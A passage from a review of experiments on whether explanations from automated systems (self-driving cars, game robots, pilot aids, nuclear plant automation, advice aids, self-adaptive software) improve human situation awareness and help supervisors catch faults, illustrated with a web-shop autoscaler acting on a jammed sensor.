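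*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) bases explanations on what the user needs to know. A level 1 explanation gives the system's inputs and outputs, such as "load is 40%, removing two servers". Level 2 gives the reason, such as "40% is below the target of 60%, and four servers would meet it". Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to decide differently, for example "if the reading stays at 40%, two more removals will follow".

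Designers can use the goal-directed task analysis described earlier to choose the content of explanations, then test users with SAGAT-style questions about the AI's behaviour. SAFE-AI also covers how users' workload should limit the content and frequency of explanations, and how to keep users' trust in line with what the system can do.

Sanneman and Shah treat awareness of the AI as only one part of a person's situation awareness. A test confined to the software's behaviour would keep queries 5 to 8 of the eight web-shop queries and drop queries 1 to 4, which are about the shop itself.

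The other framework, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, starts from what the software should show. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) discuss it in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Under SAT, an agent should show its current actions and goals at level 1, its reasoning at level 2, and its predictions and their uncertainty at level 3.

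A prediction can be very useful to a supervisor because the supervisor can see when it turns out wrong. Suppose the scaler adds "expecting load on the remaining four servers to rise to 60%". The reading rises to 60% after a sound removal but stays at 40% with the jammed sensor, so an operator who remembers the prediction has a reason to doubt the sensor.

SAT is a reasonable checklist for designers, but in 2020 the evidence for it was thin. In a review for Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning and colleagues examined whether displays based on SAT followed the model and whether the model predicted how people would perform. Designers had put the same kind of information at different SAT levels, even within the laboratory that developed the model. Performance and trust improved in some experiments but not in others.

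The results for situation awareness were weaker still. Three of the papers reported no situation-awareness results, one found several of the predicted effects, all small, and another found no effect. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to call the model validated, and suggested that experiments include a control condition to test its predictions more thoroughly.

### A self-driving car that shows what it has recognised

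Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They worked with a planner that scores 146 possible paths for the car and takes the best one. They added a layer that turns the planner's internal calculations into probabilities for familiar concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist", and made each path's score depend only on these probabilities, which the driver sees as percentages. The explanation therefore shows the information that determined the choice, whereas many other methods produce a plausible reason afterwards.

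An explanation can be faithful to the planner and still be wrong about the road. Averaged over the concepts, only 23% of the new layer's detections were correct. On a private test track, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the concept "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, and the car braked in the same place after the team removed the cone. There was no stopped vehicle, so the explanation was faithful but based on false data, like "load is 40%". It helped because the driver could see that the road was empty.

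Kenny and colleagues measured awareness using driving videos from Las Vegas. A person drove the car while the planner ran in the background, and the researchers picked clips in which the human driving resembled the planner's behaviour. Six clips showed surprising behaviour, such as an unnecessary stop, and six showed unsurprising behaviour. The analysis included 99 of the 100 people recruited online. Fifty-one saw the concept percentages, and a control group of 48 saw speed and steering data. After each clip, the screen went blank and viewers answered six two-choice questions, four on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection.

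The table gives the effect of explanations as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. Positive values favour explanations.

| Level | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three gains for surprising clips were significant. If scores follow a bell curve, the average viewer with explanations did better than about 90% of the control group on perception, 84% on comprehension and 73% on projection.

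The perception result is the largest but the least informative. Its questions were about the car's inputs, and the concept display nearly showed viewers the answers, unlike the speed and steering data. Each perception score also averaged 24 answers, compared with six for each of the other levels, and a less noisy score gives a larger *d* for the same real improvement. The projection result is the most convincing of the three because viewers had to say what the car would do if something were different, which the display did not show.

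Explanations may well have made people worse at understanding ordinary behaviour. For comprehension of unsurprising clips, *d* was −0.51, which with groups of this size has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.91 to −0.11 and a p-value of about 0.01 before correction for multiple tests. None of the differences for these clips was significant after correction. Kenny and colleagues take this to mean that explanations did no harm there, but the comprehension result makes that less certain. Worse understanding would be a serious problem for a supervisor, because most adaptations are ordinary and misunderstanding them could lead to needless overrides.

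No participant in this part of the research had to deal with a failure. The clips showed a person driving, and the viewers had no controls. The planner failed on the test track, where a safety driver was ready to take over, but the researchers studied how well drivers could explain and predict the car's behaviour, not how quickly or how well they intervened.

### A robot partner that shows its rules

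Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured awareness and performance in separate experiments because they thought freezes would interfere with the work. Both experiments used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. A robot partner collected wood and stone and crafted some items, while the human built an 89-piece house.

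The study compared three displays, all of which showed the game from the robot's point of view. One had no explanation, and another gave a short status, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The most detailed display showed the robot's whole decision tree, a branching diagram of the conditions it checked and the action each led to, with the current branch highlighted.

In the awareness experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The video stopped every two minutes for nine questions, three for each level of situation awareness. The regular timing made the stops predictable, which Endsley advises against, although the timing was the same for every display.

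Neither explanation improved perception significantly. Both improved comprehension, and the decision tree did so more than the status. Only the tree improved projection.

The questions suggest why. Most of the perception questions were about the game, such as how much wood was in the shared chest or how many planks were already on the house. The comprehension questions were about the robot's rules, such as whether it could chop birch wood under its current strategy and whether it took account of the wood in the chest. Anyone who remembered the tree could answer both. Many of the projection questions were about which conditions would make the robot do a particular thing, which the tree also showed. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a small set of rules from a diagram and recall it with the screen hidden, but not that they understood the state of the game any better.

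In the performance experiment, 30 people each built a house with the robot, and the researchers timed how long each team took. Everyone had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, but their times in an earlier solo build fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the other 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with the short status than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts took longer when they had explanations (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own plan.

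Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a cooperative robot, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. The researchers divided the players after seeing their build times, and the result for experts only just reached significance. Workload ratings did not differ between the displays. The players answered no awareness questions, so the experiment cannot show that the slower experts knew more about the robot.

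The robot followed its rules correctly in both experiments. No one had a failure to notice or an action to reverse.

### A panel of reasons for busy pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested software closer to self-adaptation, because it kept changing how it shared the work with its user. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving target centred and balancing fuel tanks. The software estimated how demanding the current combination of tasks was. It took over a task when the estimate was too high and gave one back when it was too low.

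In half of the sessions, pilots had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. It also gave them some influence over how the software decided, so the comparison mixes information with control. Separately, the researchers varied whether the software switched tasks by itself (forced) or suggested a switch and left the decision to the pilot (voluntary). SAGAT scores ran from 0 to 1:

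| Average score | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With the panel, average comprehension was lower but average projection was much higher, and the difference in projection was the panel's strongest effect on any SAGAT score (F(1, 23) = 34.98, p < 0.001). Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel lowered both scores and raised workload, and they recommend hiding such displays by default in flight. The averages don't support their claims about projection and workload.

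The mistake probably comes from overlooking a minus sign. Vogl and colleagues combined their awareness measures into an index that best separated sessions with the panel from sessions without it. They took the higher scores in sessions without the panel as evidence of better projection. But projection has a negative weight in that index (−2.03), so a higher score goes with worse projection, which matches the table.

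The workload claim has a similar problem. Pilots' ratings on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, averaged 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. Two performance measures did differ significantly, both in the panel's favour. Multitasking efficiency rose from about 0.63 to 0.80, and the score for watching the lights rose from about 65 to 67. The researchers had reversed these scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and they seem to have forgotten this when they interpreted the results.

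However, the gain in projection may be misleading. In the forced sessions without the panel, the average score was 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is what we would see if each of the 24 pilots answered one all-or-nothing question and five got it right. The standard deviations in the other three conditions were between 0.14 and 0.24, which suggests that pilots answered several questions or could receive partial credit. If the projection questions differed between conditions, the comparison means little. Also, one of the sample questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has nothing to do with understanding the automation.

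The remaining effect is a fall in comprehension, mostly in the forced sessions, where scores fell from 0.70 to 0.57. In the voluntary sessions they fell from 0.85 to 0.82. A sample question asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Pilots who had made the switches themselves would naturally remember them better. When the software switched tasks without being asked, a panel of workload figures may have drawn the pilots' attention away from the changes.

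The automation was designed to score about 80% on most tasks, and it made noticeable errors throughout, such as tuning the wrong radio channel. The researchers did not score whether pilots caught these errors. Pilots could switch tasks in the voluntary sessions but could not intervene at all in the forced ones.

### Results from ships' navigators

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 34 professional navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, and their awareness was better when the system was more transparent. Interpreting a display is an important part of supervision, but it is an easier test than steering a ship out of trouble. The task did not include catching a failure or taking control.

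Results at sea are also mixed. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, added layers of information to a similar system. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, but the layers did not improve awareness evenly across the three levels. The researchers also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making, which fits the concern that people who read a machine's reasoning may reason less themselves.

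### Better ratings without better awareness

People can like an explanation more without learning more from it. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kap (2022) had 46 people lead a simulated search-and-rescue team that included a software agent. For some participants, the agent chose an explanation style suited to a team leader in each situation, while for the others it chose styles at random.

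Kap found no significant improvement in situation awareness or team performance with adapted explanations. Participants who received them trusted the agent more, found it easier to understand, were more satisfied with what it told them and felt that it took them into account more.

Both groups had explanations, so the experiment does not test whether having an explanation is better than having none. It could also have missed a real improvement in awareness, because an experiment with two groups of 23 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Still, with only the ratings, the result would have looked like a clear success.

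The Minecraft players' ratings also did not match their performance. They rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the robot with no explanation, and they felt closer to it. But the tree did not make novices faster, and explanations slowed the experts down.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people were doing as well as in what they saw:

| Experiment | What participants did | Did the automation fail? | Did they have to intervene? |
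|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and colleagues, online test | Watched short clips | No, a person was driving | No |
| Paleja and colleagues, awareness | Watched a game | No | No |
| Paleja and colleagues, performance | Built a house with the robot | No | No |
| Vogl and colleagues | Did four tasks at once | Small errors throughout | Only to accept or reject switches, in half the sessions |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | Interpreted a display | Catching failures was not the task | No |

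**Overlap between questions and explanations** accounts for more of the pattern than anything else. When the questions are sorted by subject instead of level, the car and robot experiments agree. People improved on questions about the software whose answers the explanation supplied or strongly suggested, but not on questions about the world. Explanations improved perception greatly for the car, where the perception questions concerned its inputs, and not at all for the robot, where most of them concerned the game. The fall in the pilots' comprehension also fits, since a panel of workload figures does not help anyone remember which tasks the software took over.

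The gains are still useful, because an operator needs to know what information the scaler is acting on. But these experiments give little reason to think that explaining the software will also help the operator understand the state of the shop.

**Watching instead of working** is a weaker candidate. People who only watched did show the clearest gains, and among people who were busy, explanations slowed the expert players and somewhat reduced the pilots' comprehension. However, workload ratings did not rise in either group, and nobody measured the awareness of the players who slowed down. The best test would give the same explanations and questions to people who watch a task and people who perform it, which none of these experiments did.

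Comparisons with the control groups may also understate the drawbacks of explanations. Kenny and colleagues gave their control group speed and steering data to equalise the amount of reading. This is a good way to isolate the value of an explanation's content, but it leaves out the drawback of having something extra to read.

Display design clearly matters. In Minecraft, one short phrase improved comprehension and made novices faster. The tree taught people more about the robot but did not help novices build, and experts did better when they saw less of the robot's reasoning. In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat and colleagues (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. Explanations differ so much that their average effect would be a poor guide to the effect of any particular message.

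Expertise alone does not explain the conflict. Experts lost time in Minecraft, but professional navigators gained awareness from a more transparent system. In another study by Kenny and colleagues, nine employees of a self-driving company and 30 members of the public watched replays from the test track. Explanations improved understanding for eight of the nine employees and 27 of the 30 others, and the size of the change was similar in both groups. Everyone saw each video first without the explanation and then with it, so a second viewing may have helped. The Army pilots had flown for about 2,600 hours on average but were new to this automation, so it is unclear whether they count as experts.

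Whether the person already has the right idea of what the system is doing may matter more. An expert player who can predict a cooperative robot gains little from being shown its rules, and a viewer gains little from an explanation of why a car stopped behind another car. Explanations help more when behaviour is puzzling. In the surprising clips, people had usually noticed that something was odd and needed help to work out why.

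That result is less encouraging for the jammed sensor than it looks. A removal based on a stale reading is faulty but doesn't surprise the operator, because it looks just like the correct removals before it and comes with the same message. The operator therefore sees nothing that needs explaining.

An explanation can sometimes expose a fault behind behaviour that looks normal, as it did in another of Kenny and colleagues' track tests. The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The engineers had not set up the planner to receive data about cyclists, and the paths it chose would have hit one. An emergency backup system was braking the car. Over repeated tests, the driver noticed the low figure and began to engage the automation at lower speeds. The driver could compare the figure with what was on the track because the cyclist was in plain view. The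 shop's operator cannot see the shoppers, and would need the order counts or page speed next to "load is 40%" to make a similar check.

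## Whether explanations help people catch and correct failures

In most of the experiments that measured awareness, the automation never failed while someone was responsible for it. The experiments below recorded how people handled problems in nuclear control rooms, partly automated cars, robot tasks and work with decision aids. Their measures are patchy, but they give more direct evidence about whether an operator of the web shop would catch the stale reading.

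### Nuclear crews and two kinds of automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two concerned automation of single components, such as controllers that hold a water level steady and interlocks that block an action until it is safe. Operators can easily overlook such devices. For example, a water level may look normal only because a controller is making up for a leak.

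The researchers made this hidden activity visible with displays that placed information about what the automation was doing beside the component it was acting on. Other displays let crews follow controllers and programs in detail, and crews also received verbal reports of what the automation had done.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, describe the results. With the more transparent displays, crews responded faster to both minor and major upsets. They detected more deviations in the plant, and they achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated the work as less complex.

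In the first experiment, the reports identified the failed equipment but not why it had failed, and the crews' ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the second, some reports also included the reason, and crews who received these rated their awareness higher. Both experiments used SART, a self-rating measure, so the higher ratings may reflect confidence rather than awareness. The faster responses and extra detections are better evidence than these ratings.

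The third experiment used much more powerful automation, which carried out the procedures for starting the whole plant from cold. Operators watched it and intervened when it stopped for them. In the less transparent condition, they had to work out the state of the start-up from plant readings alone. In the more transparent condition, they also had two displays that presented the automation as an agent and showed the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions, and a history of what the agent had done.

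Operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less often when they had the agent displays. They achieved their goals about equally well in both conditions and rated their own performance about the same. Workload did not differ, nor did scores on a test of how well they kept an overview of the plant.

The third experiment changed several things at once, so it does not establish that transparency works for simple automation but fails for agents. The automation ran the whole plant, the operators mostly watched, and the new information was on separate screens instead of beside the components. Any of these could have caused the loss. van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the separate screens attracted attention and that operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant together. Operators may also have felt that the displays made checking unnecessary, which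 would fit the drop in checks just as well. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending transparency to agents.

In the web shop, the first two experiments correspond to showing the age of the load reading beside the reading. The third corresponds to a separate page that lists the scaler's past and planned changes, and an operator reading that page is not looking at checkout times.

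The faults in these experiments were plant upsets, such as failed equipment. Noticing a failed pump is different from noticing that the automation has made a bad decision, the objection Wickens and Onnasch's group raised against the stuck-valve study. The first two experiments are good evidence that visible automation helps people deal with plant upsets, but weaker evidence that it helps them catch the automation's own mistakes.

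Researchers at the same Norwegian laboratory in Halden have since turned to that problem. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes a simulator programme in which operators work alone and face systemic failures. In one kind of scenario, the automation keeps working toward its goals without detecting that equipment has failed, which hides the failure from the operator. An autoscaler that keeps acting on readings from a jammed sensor would be a similar case. The programme is also meant to test ways of supporting operators in such cases.

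### Silent failures on the road

Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied mistakes made by the automation itself, called silent failures, in which a partly automated car misses a hazard, gives no warning and keeps driving. Forty-eight drivers sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself around a town. It failed six times for each driver, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board or a parked car pulled into the lane.

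Each driver had one of four windscreen displays for the whole drive:

- **Boxes** around the objects that the car had detected, with labels.
- **A path**, which was a green line showing where the car planned to go over the next three to five seconds, with its stopping distance shaded.
- **Both** the boxes and the path.
- **Neither**, as the control condition.

During a failure, the displays accurately showed the car's mistaken view of the road. Either the pedestrian had no box, or the green line ran straight through the place where the pedestrian was about to be. Drivers could use the explanation to spot the fault only if they compared it with the road.

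The published summary covers 218 of the 288 planned failures, and drivers took over in 186 of those 218 (85%). The type of display had no significant effect on whether drivers took over (χ²(3) = 4.88, p = 0.2), and it dropped out of the statistical model for how early they took over. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly, by raising drivers' awareness, which made takeovers more likely.

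Their analysis splits the effect of a display into a part that runs through awareness and a direct part that covers everything else. The overall effect is the sum:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through awareness} + \text{direct effect}$$

Adding up their estimates gives the following comparison with the control condition. The units are roughly standard deviations of a driver's underlying tendency to take over.

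| Display | Through awareness | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| Path | +0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

All three effects through awareness were significant, and none of the direct effects was. But a car's owner would care about the total effect. For the path display, the apparent benefit through awareness disappears when the direct effect is added. For the boxes, a total effect of 0.44 would raise the takeover rate from, say, 80% to about 90%, a worthwhile increase. But the direct effect alone has a 95% confidence interval from −0.68 to 0.70, so the experiment can't distinguish that increase from no increase.

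The claim about awareness has a worse problem, because drivers rated their own awareness after each takeover, or after the scenario ended without one. People may rate their awareness higher when things have gone well, so catching the failure could have raised the rating, rather than greater awareness helping drivers catch the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings, but the claim still depends on those ratings.

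The displays had a clearer effect on trust. Drivers who saw the path trusted the car 15.5 points more than the control group, and those who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it 20.8 points more (individual ratings ran from 0 to 91). The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly. So the two displays that showed the car's plan increased drivers' trust in a car that kept failing, with no clear sign that drivers caught more of its failures. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement or decline in how many failures they caught.

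Other circumstances mattered much more than the display. Drivers took over far more often by day than at night, and far more often when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it. A visible hazard gave them about 1.1 seconds more lead time, and darkness cost them about 0.6. (The discussion credits drivers with greater awareness at night, but in the results their ratings were lower at night.)

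A takeover meant turning the wheel by more than 10° or pressing the brake past 10% of its travel before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event as though the driver had avoided the hazard. Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h reacted half a second before impact. The car would have 7 metres left but need 12 metres to stop, even under hard braking at 8 m/s², and the takeover would still count as a success. The takeover rate therefore measures whether drivers detected the hazard and started to respond, but gives little evidence of whether they corrected the failure.

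Sensitivity also cannot be calculated, because the researchers classed takeovers at other times as errors but do not report how many there were. Every driver had already experienced one silent failure in the practice drive, so no failure in the experiment was a driver's first.

### Robots that stop or stray

It is easier to see that a household robot has stopped halfway through a task than to work out why and what to do about it. In 2021, Das, Banerjee and Chernova studied which explanations help people without technical training identify a failure and a solution when a robot is picking up and moving objects in a home. The most useful explanations described the context of the failure and the robot's earlier actions.

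Finding a solution is better evidence of understanding than identifying the failure. An explanation that describes the context can come close to stating the cause, but people still have to work out a remedy from the cause.

Explanations like these are suited to failures the scaler can detect. If it adds three servers and none responds, it can report that, and the operator can start the repair. In the jammed-sensor case, the scaler has no record of a failure, so it cannot explain one.

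In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, participants supervised a simple robot and had to put it back whenever it strayed from its track. Some received messages giving only what the robot had detected and how it was responding, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. For others, the messages also gave the purpose, which was to avoid a collision. The longer messages raised workload and improved neither awareness nor performance. This is unsurprising, since most people can guess why a robot steers around an obstacle, but it shows that a longer explanation can add workload even when the extra information isn't needed.

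### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Much of the research on reviewing AI output uses a different set-up, in which a model gives an estimate or a recommendation and a person decides whether to accept it. In an influential early example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model made the same predictions for everyone, but only some participants could see how it arrived at them.

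Seeing a simple model's workings helped people predict what it would do, but did not generally lead them to follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were less able to detect and correct the mistake. The researchers thought the extra information had overloaded them. The models were short formulas, so the result belongs to an earlier period of AI, but it remains a useful warning because the explanation was completely accurate and people could understand it.

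Experiments with military planning aids have had more encouraging results. Participants typically received a plan for sending unmanned vehicles to a site and had to judge whether it was the best one. The basic displays showed little more than the plan, while fuller ones added the aid's reasoning and sometimes its predictions and their uncertainty.

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments of this type. Three found that more transparency made people better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, and one found no such effect. In those three, people improved at both, so they had become better at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones, not just more willing to accept or reject proposals in general. This is the best evidence in this section that explanations can help people catch mistakes.

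The conditions were favourable, though, because participants knew the criteria for a good plan and the displays supplied facts that bore on those criteria. Participants also had to judge every proposal, so nobody could miss a mistake by failing to look. A supervisor of the web shop, however, may go for weeks without being asked to judge anything. Most participants in this field are also not experts, as 12 of the 17 experiments in the review used students or other laypeople.

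Other results with fallible advice are less consistent. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency usually makes people's use of advice more accurate, but some experiments found no benefit, and accuracy sometimes fell because people became biased towards agreeing with the advice. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in sensitivity or criterion across the datasets with explanations that they reanalysed.

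*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret an apparent success. Participants steered a simulated ship to avoid another ship, with an aid that recommended a direction. They had to turn on 32 trials, and the aid recommended the wrong direction on four of these. They knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it erred.

In the first experiment, 72 students received instructions describing what the aid took into account, including the rules of navigation. They followed its advice more than participants in an earlier experiment had, and they steered more safely. But the aid had also changed. The earlier version did not account for the rules of navigation, which generally call for a right turn, and participants had followed 89% of its advice to turn right but only 63% of its advice to turn left. The new version favored right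 turns. People may have followed it more because its advice matched what they had learned, and might have done so without an explanation.

Following advice more often can also raise the performance score while more errors slip through, as in the earlier example with 100 adaptations. Suppose someone follows the aid on a share *c* of trials, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise turns the other way. If the aid is right on a share *r* of trials, then

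$$\text{correct turns} = c\,r + (1-c)(1-r)$$

The aid was right on 28 of 32 trials, so *r* is 0.875. In the earlier experiment, people followed the advice 71% of the time, which would give 66% correct turns under this assumption. If an explanation raised compliance to 90%, correct turns would rise to 80%. But the share of wrong advice that people rejected would fall from 29% to 10%.

The second experiment was a fairer test. Half of the participants saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, and the others did not. Confidence was related to problem difficulty, so participants could in principle have used it to judge when to be suspicious, but seeing it brought no benefit. People followed the advice less on harder problems, where the aid was less reliable and they trusted it less.

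Two analyses that pooled earlier studies reached different conclusions about transparency. Pharmer and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that covered both normal operation and automation failures. It found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning aid to plan maintenance, and found no evidence that a rationale for the aid's output improved how they relied on it.

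These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because failing to establish an average benefit in ten studies does not show that there is none. The bigger problem is that neither average measures whether explanations help people catch and correct faults. Automation in experiments is usually right, and people often rely on it too little, so an explanation that simply encourages them to agree will raise the average, as it did in the ship example.

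### What the experiments recorded

The table lists the main experiments by the fault that people faced and the comparison that the researchers made.

| Experiment | Fault | Comparison | Main measures | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiments 1 and 2 | Upsets in the plant | More or less visible component automation | Detections, response time, goals achieved | Whether crews would catch the automation's own mistakes |
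| Skraaning and Jamieson, experiment 3 | Upsets during an automated start-up | Agent displays or plant readings alone | Detections, checks, goals achieved | Whether the kind of automation or the separate screens caused the loss |
| Wang and colleagues | The car misses a hazard | Boxes, path, both or neither | Takeovers, lead time | False takeovers, and driving after a takeover |
| Das, Banerjee and Chernova | A robot fails at a household task | Different kinds of explanation | Choice of failure and solution | Whether people would notice a less obvious failure |
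| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's price is badly wrong | Workings visible or hidden | How far people corrected the price | Whether they would notice while busy with other work |
| Pharmer and colleagues, experiment 2 | The aid recommends the wrong turn | Confidence visible or hidden | Compliance, distance between ships, trust | Unprompted detection, since every trial called for a decision |

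The best data on false alarms come from experiments that require a decision every time, while the experiments closest to supervision provide the least. No experiment in the table includes both an unexpected mistake by the automation and a full record of how people responded.

### How explanations help and how they harm

An explanation can help by exposing a false premise. The strongest evidence comes from the planning aids, where people rejected more of the bad proposals without rejecting more of the good ones. To spot a false premise, people need a second source of information, such as the planners' criteria or the drivers' view of the road. The evidence that drivers compared the explanation with the road is inconclusive, and a missing box is easy to overlook even with the road in view.

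The evidence on whether explanations help by **directing attention** is mixed, and all of it comes from the same laboratory. Crews noticed more when the information appeared beside the component it concerned, and less when it appeared on separate agent displays. The experiments differed in too many ways to show that position caused the difference, but position is the easiest thing for a designer to change. A message on the page-speed chart would at least keep the operator looking at the shop.

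Explanations probably also **speed up diagnosis**, at least when the system can report what has broken. The nuclear crews responded faster in the first two experiments, and people helping a household robot did better when they knew the context of its failure. But the nuclear crews may have noticed the fault sooner rather than understood it faster, and the robot's failure was already obvious. There is little evidence that explanations speed up diagnosis of faults the software has not recognised.

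The harm that designers fear most is **persuasion**, in which a plausible reason makes people accept a bad decision. Several findings suggest that this happens. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency increased dependence on automation, some experiments with fallible advice found a bias towards agreeing, and the path display raised trust in a failing car. In another experiment from van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots checked an aid's proposed diversions less when it was more transparent. Fewer checks are harmless if the explanation already contains what a check would have found, but if the explanation rests on a stale reading, only a check would have protected the pilots from the error.

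Higher trust alone is poor evidence of persuasion. Pharmer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much people trusted the aid and how often they followed it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it. Persuasion doesn't explain the apartment experiments very well either, since people who saw the model's workings did not generally follow it more closely. They seem to have been too occupied with the workings to notice an absurd price.

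The evidence that explanations slow people down is weak. In the experiments where people judged proposals, responses were slower with more transparency in one, faster in two and no different in another. Reading an explanation takes time, but so does working out the same facts without help. Explanations probably slow people down most when they already know what the explanation says, like the expert Minecraft players who built more slowly.

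**Added load** rarely appears in questionnaire ratings. Only two of the experiments in the review reported an increase in workload, and the nuclear crews found component automation less demanding when they could see it. Vogl and colleagues' pilots gave the same average workload rating with and without the extra panel. In the third nuclear experiment, operators with agent displays also reported no more workload than the others, but they missed more of what was happening in the plant. An explanation can take attention away from the process without making the job feel harder, so a designer who relied on workload ratings would have approved those displays.

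## A trial of explanations for software adaptations

Researchers have proposed many ways for self-adaptive software to explain itself, but they have rarely tested whether the explanations help an operator catch a faulty adaptation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies. Only 24 described a system that could, at least in principle, explain its own behaviour while running, and most of these were largely conceptual. The review found no accepted standard for evaluating such systems. Many researchers preferred automatically calculated scores because studies with people are slow and expensive.

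*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests software that explains why a bike-sharing system moved bikes between stations. Each explanation describes a similar situation in which the system would have decided differently. The paper compares four methods by how often they produced an explanation, how long they took, and whether the situation described was possible. Three methods took an average of 35 to 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth took less than a millisecond, after about 16 hours of training, but 18% of the situations it described broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

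Those delays would matter to a supervisor. The web shop's pages slow down about a minute after the faulty removal, so the slowest method's reason would arrive two minutes after the damage became visible. But the scores do not show whether anyone would understand the reason or act on it. *Harmonica* (2026), which presents a self-adaptive system for running machine-learning services, includes a user study. Participants rated how easy the system was to install (4.58 out of 5) and how intuitive its adaptation policies were to define (4.08), but these ratings do not measure whether users can catch faults.

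### Engineers reading a learning system's reasons

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) came closer, with 54 software engineers as participants and software much like the web shop's. A simulated website could add servers, remove them, or show less optional content. It chose its adaptations by reinforcement learning, that is, it learned from a numerical reward which actions worked well. A dashboard split that reward into user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, and showed how much each had contributed to a decision. It also marked the decisions where the software's choice was uncertain.

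The engineers used the dashboard to answer eight single-choice questions about a short excerpt of the website's behaviour. The questions covered why the system was in a particular state, why it had made one decision instead of another, and which goal it was pursuing. On average, participants answered 76% correctly, compared with 21% for guessing. Scores on individual questions ranged from 61% to 94%. Participants gave 0.67 correct answers per minute, or roughly one every minute and a half. (The article misstates this as two-thirds of a minute per answer.) When they rated the dashboard, 64% of their answers about its usefulness and 53% of those about its ease of use were positive.

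This is good evidence that engineers can read the dashboard, but it doesn't show that the dashboard helps them supervise, because nobody had a fault to catch or a decision to reverse. Metzger and colleagues deliberately left out a group without the dashboard, arguing that the comparison would have been unfair because those engineers could only have guessed. They would indeed have had to guess the software's internal goals, just as nobody can name the scaler's reading without seeing it. But a test of catching faults could fairly include such a group, because anyone can see that pages are slow.

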